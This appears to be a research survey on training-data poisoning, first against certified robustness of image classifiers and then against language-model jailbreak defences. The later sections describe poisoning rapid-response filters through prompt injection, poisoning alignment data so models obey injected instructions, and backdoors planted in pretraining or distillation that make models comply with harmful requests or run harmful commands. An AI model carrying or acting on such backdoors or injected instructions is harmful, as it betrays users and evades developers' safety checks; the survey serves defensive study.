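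A vote count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. Mehra and colleagues replace it with the model's average confidence over the noisy copies, which varies smoothly. They repeatedly train the crafting model for a while on the current data, estimate how changing the poison would affect the radius through the trained parameters, and adjust the poison. Most attacks on adversarial training use shortcuts to avoid this nested problem. Solving it this way is slow, and Mehra and colleagues didn't attempt ImageNet.

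They targeted ships in CIFAR-10, with a poison budget of 0.03 (just under 8/255), and the digit 8 in MNIST, with a budget of 0.1. These are results with σ at 0.25, averaged over five models. Each cell gives the figure for clean training data and then for poisoned data:

| Dataset and training method | Average certified radius | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian augmentation | 0.521 / 0.059 | 85.8% / 26.8% |
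| CIFAR-10, MACER | 0.593 / 0.379 | 83.8% / 72.4% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | 0.504 / 0.271 | 78.8% / 55.8% |
| MNIST, Gaussian augmentation | 0.896 / 0.325 | 98.9% / 72.0% |
| MNIST, MACER | 0.915 / 0.431 | 99.6% / 79.8% |
| MNIST, SmoothAdv | 0.896 / 0.672 | 99.2% / 93.2% |

Mehra and colleagues say the radius fell by more than 30%. That is true of most of their results, but in four of their fifteen settings, which include larger noise levels, it fell by between 25% and 27%. Poison crafted against one training method also reduced the radius under the others.

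Every certificate still holds for the poisoned model. If the smoothed classifier labels a ship correctly with a certified radius of 0.06, no change smaller than that will alter the label, however the attacker tampered with the training data. But poisoning reduces how much the certificates cover, and this reflects a real loss of robustness, not just a looser proof. On CIFAR-10, the average change that PGD needed to fool the smoothed classifier fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

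Part of the drop in the average radius comes from ships that the model now misclassifies, which count as zero. Dividing the average by the share of ships classified correctly removes this effect. For Gaussian augmentation on CIFAR-10, the resulting average fell from about 0.61 to 0.22, so the poison also made the model less robust on the ships it still classified correctly.

This attack is easier to notice than a stability attack, because accuracy on the target class falls too. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy might still miss it. If the other nine classes were unaffected, the fall from 85.8% to 26.8% on ships would lower overall accuracy by about six percentage points.

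Mehra and colleagues explain the effect with a linear classifier on one feature, with equally many examples in two classes. Training by least squares puts the boundary halfway between the two class averages, and an example's certified radius is its distance from that boundary. The best attack moves every training example of the target class away from the other class by the full poison budget. This shifts the boundary in the same direction by half the budget, which reduces the certified radius of each correctly classified test example of the target class by up to that amount. As in a stability attack, the poison makes the training examples easier to classify than the test examples.

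### Carrying bounds through training

A smoothing certificate can't show what the model would have answered if nobody had touched the data. For that, the proof has to cover every model that training could have produced. Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, replace each of the model's weights with an interval that must contain its value, whatever an attacker did within the stated limits. The intervals start with zero width, because the attacker can't influence the initial weights. For each batch, the method then does the following:

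1. Pass each example through the network, using intervals for the weights and for any colour values or labels the attacker may have changed. This gives an interval for each output.
2. Work backwards through the network to get an interval for each example's gradient.
3. Combine these into an interval [g_L, g_U] for the average gradient, allowing for up to n altered examples in the batch.
4. Update each weight's interval [θ_L, θ_U] with the learning rate α:

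$$\theta_L \leftarrow \theta_L - \alpha\, g_U, \qquad \theta_U \leftarrow \theta_U - \alpha\, g_L.$$

Suppose a weight lies between 0.50 and 0.52, its gradient lies between 0.1 and 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.1. After the update, the weight lies between 0.47 and 0.51, so its interval doubles in width. After training, the developer runs a test input through the network with the final intervals. If the network gives the same label for every combination of weights in those intervals, no permitted attack could have changed the answer. To cover attacks on the test input as well, the developer replaces its colour values with intervals.

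The intervals can never shrink. In ordinary training, the gradient often lowers a weight that is too high and raises one that is too low, so two slightly different runs can come back together. Interval arithmetic does not capture this correction because it treats a weight and its gradient as unrelated. The bounds are therefore tightest for small networks, large batches and few training steps.

Sosnin and colleagues cover attackers who make small changes to the inputs or labels of up to n examples, remove n examples, or replace n examples with anything. In the last case, the developer has to clip every entry of each example's gradient to the range [−κ, κ]. In a batch of b examples, the n replacements can then add at most nκ/b to each entry of the average gradient in either direction. The proofs assume that the order of the data, the initial weights and the training settings are fixed, so they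 don't cover an attacker who takes part in training.

The method also loses precision because it chooses the worst n examples separately for each weight, while a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Sosnin and colleagues measured this loss on a toy problem with ten weights and 128 training points, where the attacker could flip one label. The method took two seconds, and the widths of its final intervals added up to 339.7. Solving for the exact limits of each weight reduced the total to 15.3 but took 54 minutes.

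### How large an attack these bounds cover

In their largest poisoning test on images, Sosnin and colleagues trained a network to classify retinal scans as normal or abnormal. They trained it on three of the four types of scan, then retrained only its last layer on batches of 6,000. Half of each batch came from the fourth type, which an attacker might have poisoned. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or 20% of the new scans, certified accuracy fell to the accuracy the network had before retraining. When only the images were changed, altering about 500 scans by slightly more than 0.02 had the same effect.

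When the attacker could also change the test image, with the same budget as for training images, certified accuracy was below 50% at a budget of 0.009 (about 2.3/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1). In a two-class problem, a model that always gives the more common answer would do at least as well, and no attack could change its answers. Most of this weakness probably comes from the attack on the test image, since Sosnin and colleagues note that the network was already vulnerable at this budget without poisoning.

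*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) used a similar interval method to produce the first deterministic certificates against combined poisoning and test-time attacks. The attacker may alter every training example. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-circles, a network trained from scratch had a certified accuracy of 75% with the training and test budgets both at 0.001. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, certified accuracy was 60% with both budgets at 0.0001, where guessing would be right about half the time.

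On the usual scale from 0 to 1, 0.0001 is about a fortieth of the smallest change in pixel value an ordinary image file can store. The MNIST result shows that the method works, but it is not yet practical as a defence. Lorenz and colleagues got better certificates by first training on 100 clean images, which left fewer training steps for the intervals to widen.

### Voting among separately trained models

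Certificates can cover more if the developer changes how the model is trained. Deep Partition Aggregation divides the training data into N parts, trains one model on each part and combines their predictions by vote. An altered example can affect only the model trained on its part, so an attacker needs many altered examples to overturn a clear majority. This holds however large the alterations are, and even if the labels are wrong.

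Sosnin and colleagues compared their intervals with published results for this voting method on MNIST, for an attacker who flips labels. Voting gave stronger guarantees in every case, but it used 3,000 models and took about 20 hours, while the intervals took a few seconds.

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines this kind of voting with randomized smoothing, so that one certificate covers both attacks. Each of the N models votes on many noisy copies of the test image. Let p be the share of all these votes that go to the winning label. An attacker who alters R training examples controls at most R of the models and can turn their votes against that label. The other models are clean but still face an altered test image. From the paper's general theorem, the answer can't change under a test-time change of ℓ2 size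 ρ if

$$\left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(1-\frac{1-p}{1-R/N}\right)-\frac{\rho}{\sigma}\right) > \frac{1}{2}.$$

With 100 models, σ at 0.25 and 90% of the votes for the winning label, the radius is 0.32 without poisoning, as in the earlier example. It falls to 0.27 with 10 altered training examples, 0.13 with 30 and zero with 40. The developer can compute these radii without a clean dataset. If the data already contains up to R altered examples, the certificate also covers the original data, so the model would have given the same answer without the attack.

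Getting 90% of the votes is difficult because dividing CIFAR-10 into 100 parts leaves 500 images for each model, and models trained on so little data make many mistakes. The paper therefore also analyses a single training procedure, DP-SGD, which clips the gradients and adds noise to them. DP-SGD was designed for differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result, and the same limit applies to a poisoned example. It trains on the whole dataset, but the added noise lowers accuracy, and the developer has to train many models to estimate how the votes would be divided. The paper tests both approaches on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

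### When more data doesn't help

These certificates concern particular training methods. Learning theory can show limits that apply to all of them. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, define a hybrid attack as poisoning followed by an attack on the test input, with both stages planned together. They ask whether a learner can still reach a low error with high probability if it has enough examples. (This is what PAC, "probably approximately correct", means.)

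Their result depends on what counts as an error. Let c be the true rule, h the learned classifier, x the original input and x̃ the altered one. In most work on adversarial examples, including the image experiments above, h makes an error when h(x̃) ≠ c(x), so the right answer is always the original label. Diochnos and colleagues instead count an error when h(x̃) ≠ c(x̃), so the right answer is the true label of the altered input.

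Suppose the true rule labels numbers above zero as positive, and an attacker changes 0.05 to −0.05. A classifier that has learned the rule perfectly labels the altered input negative. The usual definition counts this as an error because the original input was positive, but the definition of Diochnos and colleagues doesn't, because the altered input really is negative. The two definitions agree for small changes to photographs, since a slightly altered photograph of a frog still shows a frog. Under the second definition, a perfect classifier makes no errors under attack, so the impossibility result can't be explained by the problem having no robust solution.

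The proof for hybrid attacks is short:

1. Choose two possible rules that disagree only on a small region, which contains a share λ of all inputs.
2. The poisoner removes every training example in that region. This is about a share λ of the data, and the remaining examples all have correct labels.
3. The learner now has no way to tell which rule is true. Whatever it learns, it is wrong on at least half of the region under one of the two rules.
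4. In many high-dimensional distributions, almost every input is close to any region that isn't extremely small. The test-time attacker can therefore move almost any input to a place where the classifier is wrong.

Suppose inputs have 3,072 independent, normally distributed features, each with a standard deviation of 1. For any region that contains 0.1% of inputs, at least 99% of inputs lie within a distance of 5.4 of it. A typical input has a length of about 55, so a change of about a tenth of that length is enough to move nearly all inputs into the region.

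If the attacker can change only test inputs, more training data shrinks the region where the learner makes errors. Diochnos and colleagues prove that the learner may need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of features if the attacker can change inputs by a small fraction of their length, but it can succeed with enough data. In a hybrid attack, which also poisons the training data, the poisoner removes the same share of the data however much there is, so the region never shrinks and no amount of data is enough. This happens even for simple rules that are easy to learn without an attack, such as which side of a flat boundary an input falls on.

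It is unclear how far the theorem applies to photographs, because it requires distributions in which small regions have many near neighbours, and nobody has proved that natural images are like this. The poisoner also has to know which examples distinguish the two rules and be able to delete them, which someone who can only alter images cannot do. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds under the usual definition of error.

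### Bounds on how well adversarial training generalizes

Another branch of theory asks how far a model's loss under attack on new data can exceed its loss under attack on the training data. In *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, Wang and colleagues bound this gap by measuring how much the model would change if one training example were replaced. For a convex loss, one pass through n examples and T steps of size α, the bound is of the order of

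$$\eta\alpha L T + \frac{\alpha v L T + \alpha\sqrt{\eta}\,L^{3/2}\,T + L\sqrt{\alpha r T}}{n}.$$

L limits how quickly the loss changes with the parameters, v measures how much gradients vary between examples, and r is how far the initial loss under attack is above the best possible. η is proportional to the training budget. The part with η outside the fraction isn't divided by n, which fits the observation that adversarial training generalizes worse as its budget grows.

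Earlier bounds for adversarial training didn't include v or r, which depend on the data, so they gave the same value for clean and poisoned data. A poison that makes the images easier to fit can lower both v and r, and Wang and colleagues use this to explain the narrow gap they found on poisoned CIFAR-100. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 with a training budget of 4/255 and a poison budget of 8/255. Ordinary error-minimizing noise, its robust version and the stability attack of Tao and colleagues all narrowed the gap on poisoned data while lowering robust accuracy.

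The bound covers only new data with the same poison, while the developer cares about clean test data. The doubled-budget theorem of Tao and colleagues can connect the two. With R(ε) for the average loss under an attack with budget ε,

$$R_{\text{clean}}(\epsilon_{\text{test}}) \le R_{\text{poisoned}}(\epsilon_{\text{poison}}+\epsilon_{\text{test}}) \le R_{\text{training}}(\epsilon_{\text{poison}}+\epsilon_{\text{test}}) + \text{gap}.$$

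The second step holds on average over training runs. Together, the steps would give a guarantee for clean data if the developer trains with the larger budget, but doing so also makes the bound on the gap larger. Nobody could use this to certify a real network yet, because the constants are unknown, the loss of a deep network isn't convex, and the version of the bound for non-convex losses assumes a smoothness that the most common networks lack.

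### What a developer could use now

Randomized smoothing gives the most practical of these guarantees, because it works with large networks and doesn't depend on how the model was trained. A developer who suspects poisoning can still rely on each certificate to cover changes to the test input. They should measure the average certified radius separately for each class, on images from a trusted source, since an average over all classes could hide an attack on one of them.

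If the attacker can alter only a few training examples, combining voting with smoothing gives a guarantee against both attacks at the scale of MNIST and CIFAR-10. This guarantee is hard to extend to data gathered from the web, because it requires more than twice as many models as there are altered examples. Carlini and colleagues priced an attack on LAION-400M at $60. It would have altered about 40,000 images, so the developer would have to train more than 80,000 models to certify against it.

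Interval bounds suit smaller tasks, such as retraining the last layer of a network on new data that might contain wrong labels. None of these methods gives a useful guarantee against a poisoner who can change every training image by 8/255, as in the stability attacks. The MNIST certificates of Lorenz and colleagues cover changes to every image, but only changes about 300 times smaller.

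## Can language models' defences against jailbreaks be poisoned in the same way?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model, such as a chatbot, to answer a request it would normally refuse. Developers defend against jailbreaks partly by training models on known ones, much as adversarial training uses altered images. Researchers have poisoned both the models and the filters around them, but most of these attacks plant a trigger, and there is less evidence that poisoning can weaken resistance to jailbreaks in general.

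### Training on known attacks

Developers first pretrain a language model by training it to predict large amounts of text. They then fine-tune it on example answers, including refusals of harmful requests, and often on preferences, which are pairs of answers with the better one marked.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes adversarial training as the basic defence against jailbreaks. Developers repeatedly find prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to respond properly to them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes adversarial training of a released product, an agent that reads web pages and acts on them for the user. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material a model reads, such as an email telling the agent to forward private files. OpenAI trained another language model to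 write prompt injections, then trained the agent on those that fooled it. The company also plans to add techniques seen in real attacks to this process.

Many developers also filter the model's prompts, its answers or both. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains two filters, one for prompts and one for answers, on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), whenever a new jailbreak gets through, a language model writes many variants of it, and the developer retrains a filter on these and on harmless requests. After seeing one example of each jailbreak strategy, the best version cut the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% for the same strategies and by 93.6% for modified ones.

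### Where the comparison with images breaks down

A filter classifies text as safe or unsafe, so it has much in common with an image classifier. A chatbot, however, produces text, and someone has to judge whether an answer is harmful before it can count as an error.

A larger difference is that text has no agreed budget. For images, the inner maximization searches all changes up to a set size, such as 8/255. A jailbreak may be a short suffix, a story or a long conversation, and no simple measure of distance covers them all. The containment argument needs a search region large enough to include the clean example, so it has no direct equivalent for text. Latent adversarial training can use a numerical limit because it changes the model's internal activations instead of its prompt, but it is hard to tell which prompts that limit covers.

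Because there is no defined region to search, protection depends on which attacks the developer trains on. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) tested adversarial training on three small models. The average success rate of attacks fell from 58% to 10%, and attacks similar to those used in training almost stopped working. But an attack that leads the model towards a harmful answer over several turns worked about as well as before.

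In adversarial training on images, the developer computes the attacks used for training. A rapid-response system instead learns from prompts that attackers send it, so attackers can put material into its training data without breaking into any system.

### Poisoning a filter through the jailbreaks it learns from

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid Poison*, tested this on a reproduction of the rapid-response framework. Their attacker can submit jailbreaks but can't change the harmless examples or any labels. A separate model checks that each submission still works as a jailbreak. The attack relies on prompt injection against the model that writes the variants.

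The filter was Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion parameters. Its training set had 6,000 examples, and the framework makes about three examples from each jailbreak, so 18 submissions were enough to poison about 1% of the data.

One goal was to make the filter block harmless requests. In the targeted versions, the attacker picks a subject, a format or a name for the filter to block. When the target was law, the poisoned filter blocked 98% of harmless questions about professional law. Across five target subjects, it blocked 77.8% of harmless questions on the target and 4.7% of those on other subjects, while an unpoisoned filter blocked almost none. The effect on harmless requests in general is less clear, because the paper's introduction gives a block rate of up to 88% with 1% of the data poisoned, but its main chart shows 39% to 50% with 5% poisoned.

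The other goal was to make the filter miss harmful requests that contain a trigger. With one trigger, it missed 96% of plainly worded harmful requests. With another, it missed between 0% and 66% of jailbreaks, depending on the strategy. The trigger also worked on strategies the filter had just been trained to catch. Huang, Chang and colleagues trained each filter until it reached at least 90% accuracy on held-out examples of every strategy, so a developer who checked only that score would have seen no problem.

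Huang, Chang and colleagues tried two defences. In the first, a language model screened submissions before the variants were written. It missed 10.3% of the poisoned submissions and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the clean ones. At that miss rate, about two of 18 poisoned submissions would get through, and an attacker could send more. The second defence used a model trained to resist prompt injection to write the variants. This cut false alarms on law questions from 98% to 0%, but they tested it only against that attack, and the attacker didn't adapt to the defence. They expect stronger prompt injections to get past it.

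The paper says that Anthropic uses the rapid-response framework in its safeguards, but the experiments didn't attack a production system. They show that the training loop can be poisoned, but they don't measure how often an attacker would get poisoned data past a company's own checks.

### Making a model easier to hijack

Shao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Prompt Injection Attacks to LLMs via Poisoning Alignment*, poisoned a model's alignment data to make it follow injected instructions more often in general, without a fixed trigger phrase. Each poisoned example contains a task followed by an injected task, and the preferred answer is a response to the injected one. An attacker could publish such examples in a public dataset or submit them as user feedback.

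For the main experiments, they took 1,000 examples from a preference dataset, added 100 poisoned ones and fine-tuned four open models. They then tested every pairing of seven tasks, such as detecting spam or summarizing text, with one as the user's task and the other as the injected task. The loose score counts an attack as successful if the model does the injected task correctly. The strict score also requires it to leave the user's task undone. These are the average scores on one of the two datasets, where 1 would mean that every attack succeeded:

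| Model | Strict score, clean data | Strict score, poisoned data | Loose score, clean data | Loose score, poisoned data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3-8b-Instruct | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemma-7b-it | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Falcon-7b-instruct | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

Part of the rise in the strict score comes from models that used to do both tasks and now do only the injected one. For Llama-3, this accounts for about 0.16 of the 0.27 increase. The other 0.11 comes from injected tasks that the model previously failed or ignored.

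The poison also worked on GPT-4o mini, which was fine-tuned on example answers through a commercial service. The model's strict score rose from 0.40 to 0.60. Llama-3 also became more vulnerable to four styles of prompt injection that weren't used to make the poison. A conventional backdoor with a fixed trigger word had almost no effect on the same test.

Poisoning barely changed scores on standard benchmarks. After clean training, Llama-3 scored 63.4% on a broad test of knowledge and 76.6% on school mathematics. After poisoned training, it scored 63.6% and 75.3%. A developer who ran only these tests would miss the damage, as with a stability attack on an image classifier.

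This experiment is still only loosely comparable to a stability attack, because the developer wasn't training the model to resist prompt injection. The poison removed some of the model's existing resistance, so the experiment is closer to deferred poisoning, which makes ordinarily trained image classifiers more fragile. The poisoned examples also reward the wrong answer, so someone reading them might notice. Nobody seems to have tried this poison on a model undergoing adversarial training against prompt injection, such as OpenAI's agent.

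### General weakness and hidden triggers

Standard safety tests can detect a model that has become generally more willing to help with harmful requests, as *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) points out, but they miss one that helps only after a trigger phrase. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) found that jailbreaks that work better as prompts also tend to do more damage in fine-tuning data, so testing jailbreaks as prompts may help developers decide which poisons to look for.

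Most of what is known about how many poisoned examples an attack needs concerns triggers. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch and found that their gibberish backdoor took hold with 250 poisoned documents at every model size, but failed with 100. The standard recipe uses about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, so their smallest models typically saw about 12 billion tokens and their largest 260 billion. The extra clean text didn't dilute the poison enough to stop the attack.

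They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. These results don't show whether causing a general loss of resistance also takes a near-constant number of poisoned examples. Shao and colleagues' experiments can't show this either, because they varied the share of poisoned examples but not the size of the clean dataset.

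### Does the poison survive safety training?

Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, they planted a trigger that made a model switch from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean text, and the backdoor slowly weakened.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then trained each model to act as an agent that runs commands on a computer. This training used clean example answers, clean safety preferences and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for completing tasks. The backdoor's trigger was meant to make the agent run a harmful command.

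When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, even the largest model did so on only 10.5% of prompts. The poisoned models' scores on clean tasks matched those of unpoisoned models.

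This shows that a pretraining backdoor can survive, but it took about 500,000 documents (the 0.1% rate), far more than 250. In a single run with 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model still produced the command on 1.4% of prompts.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that safety training worked much better against a backdoor planted during fine-tuning. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (about 90) made models comply with more than 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Preference training on clean data then cut the compliance rate to nearly zero in all four models tested.

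Poisoning the preferences as well brought the behaviour back. On the smallest model, poisoning 0.5% of the example answers and 1% of the preferences gave a success rate of 100%. Putting all 1.5% into the preferences gave 92.8%, so most of the effect in this case could come from that later stage. With a different method, based on reinforcement learning, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both worked on the larger models.

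Clean preference training may remove more of the first backdoor than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it only deactivates the backdoor, but in their three-stage experiment, when a clean stage came between two poisoned stages, the later poison couldn't bring the backdoor back.

The two studies' results may differ because of what their safety data covers. Sanderson and colleagues planted compliance with harmful requests, and preference training teaches models to refuse very similar requests. Hu and colleagues planted a command in ordinary computer tasks, which safety preference data rarely covers. They also used much more poison and added it earlier in training, so an experiment would have to vary these factors separately to find which ones explain the difference.

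Clean safety training isn't a reliable defence even against jailbreak backdoors. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack* that earlier backdoors mostly failed after renewed safety training or other defences, but a newer design survived all seven defences they tried.

Longer training can also make a backdoor more effective. *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?* (2026) studied student models learning safe behaviour from a teacher with a backdoor. With ten poisoned examples, 1% of the data, the trigger almost never worked on a student the same size as the teacher after eight passes through the data. After 16 passes, it worked about 67% of the time, while the student stayed safe on prompts without the trigger. On a student smaller than the teacher, 1% poison had almost no effect even after 16 passes.

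### Which image findings carry over?

Several findings about image classifiers now have a rough counterpart in language models, but the experiments differ in ways that affect what they show.

| Finding for image classifiers | Closest test on language models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Poison lowers robustness and leaves ordinary accuracy intact | Shao and colleagues: more prompt injections succeed, and benchmark scores barely change | No adversarial training against prompt injection |
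| Poison causes an error on one chosen input | Huang, Chang and colleagues: a filter blocks harmless requests on a chosen subject | The target is a group of requests |
| A trigger switches off a model's robustness | Huang, Chang and colleagues: a filter misses harmful requests that contain a trigger | The filter learns from collected attacks and their variants, without a worst-case search |
| Poison works better after longer training | *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*: a student picks up a backdoor late in training | The teacher already has the backdoor |
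| Adversarial training makes some triggers easier to plant | No known test | – |
| A larger training budget restores lost robustness | No known test | Prompts have no agreed budget |

As the last row shows, developers of language models lack one of the more effective responses to a stability attack. A developer who suspects that someone has poisoned a jailbreak filter can train on more kinds of attack, but has no equivalent of the doubled-budget bound for calculating how many are enough. It is therefore more important to control what enters the training loop. In tests by Huang, Chang and colleagues, the most effective control was a variant-writing model that ignored injected instructions.
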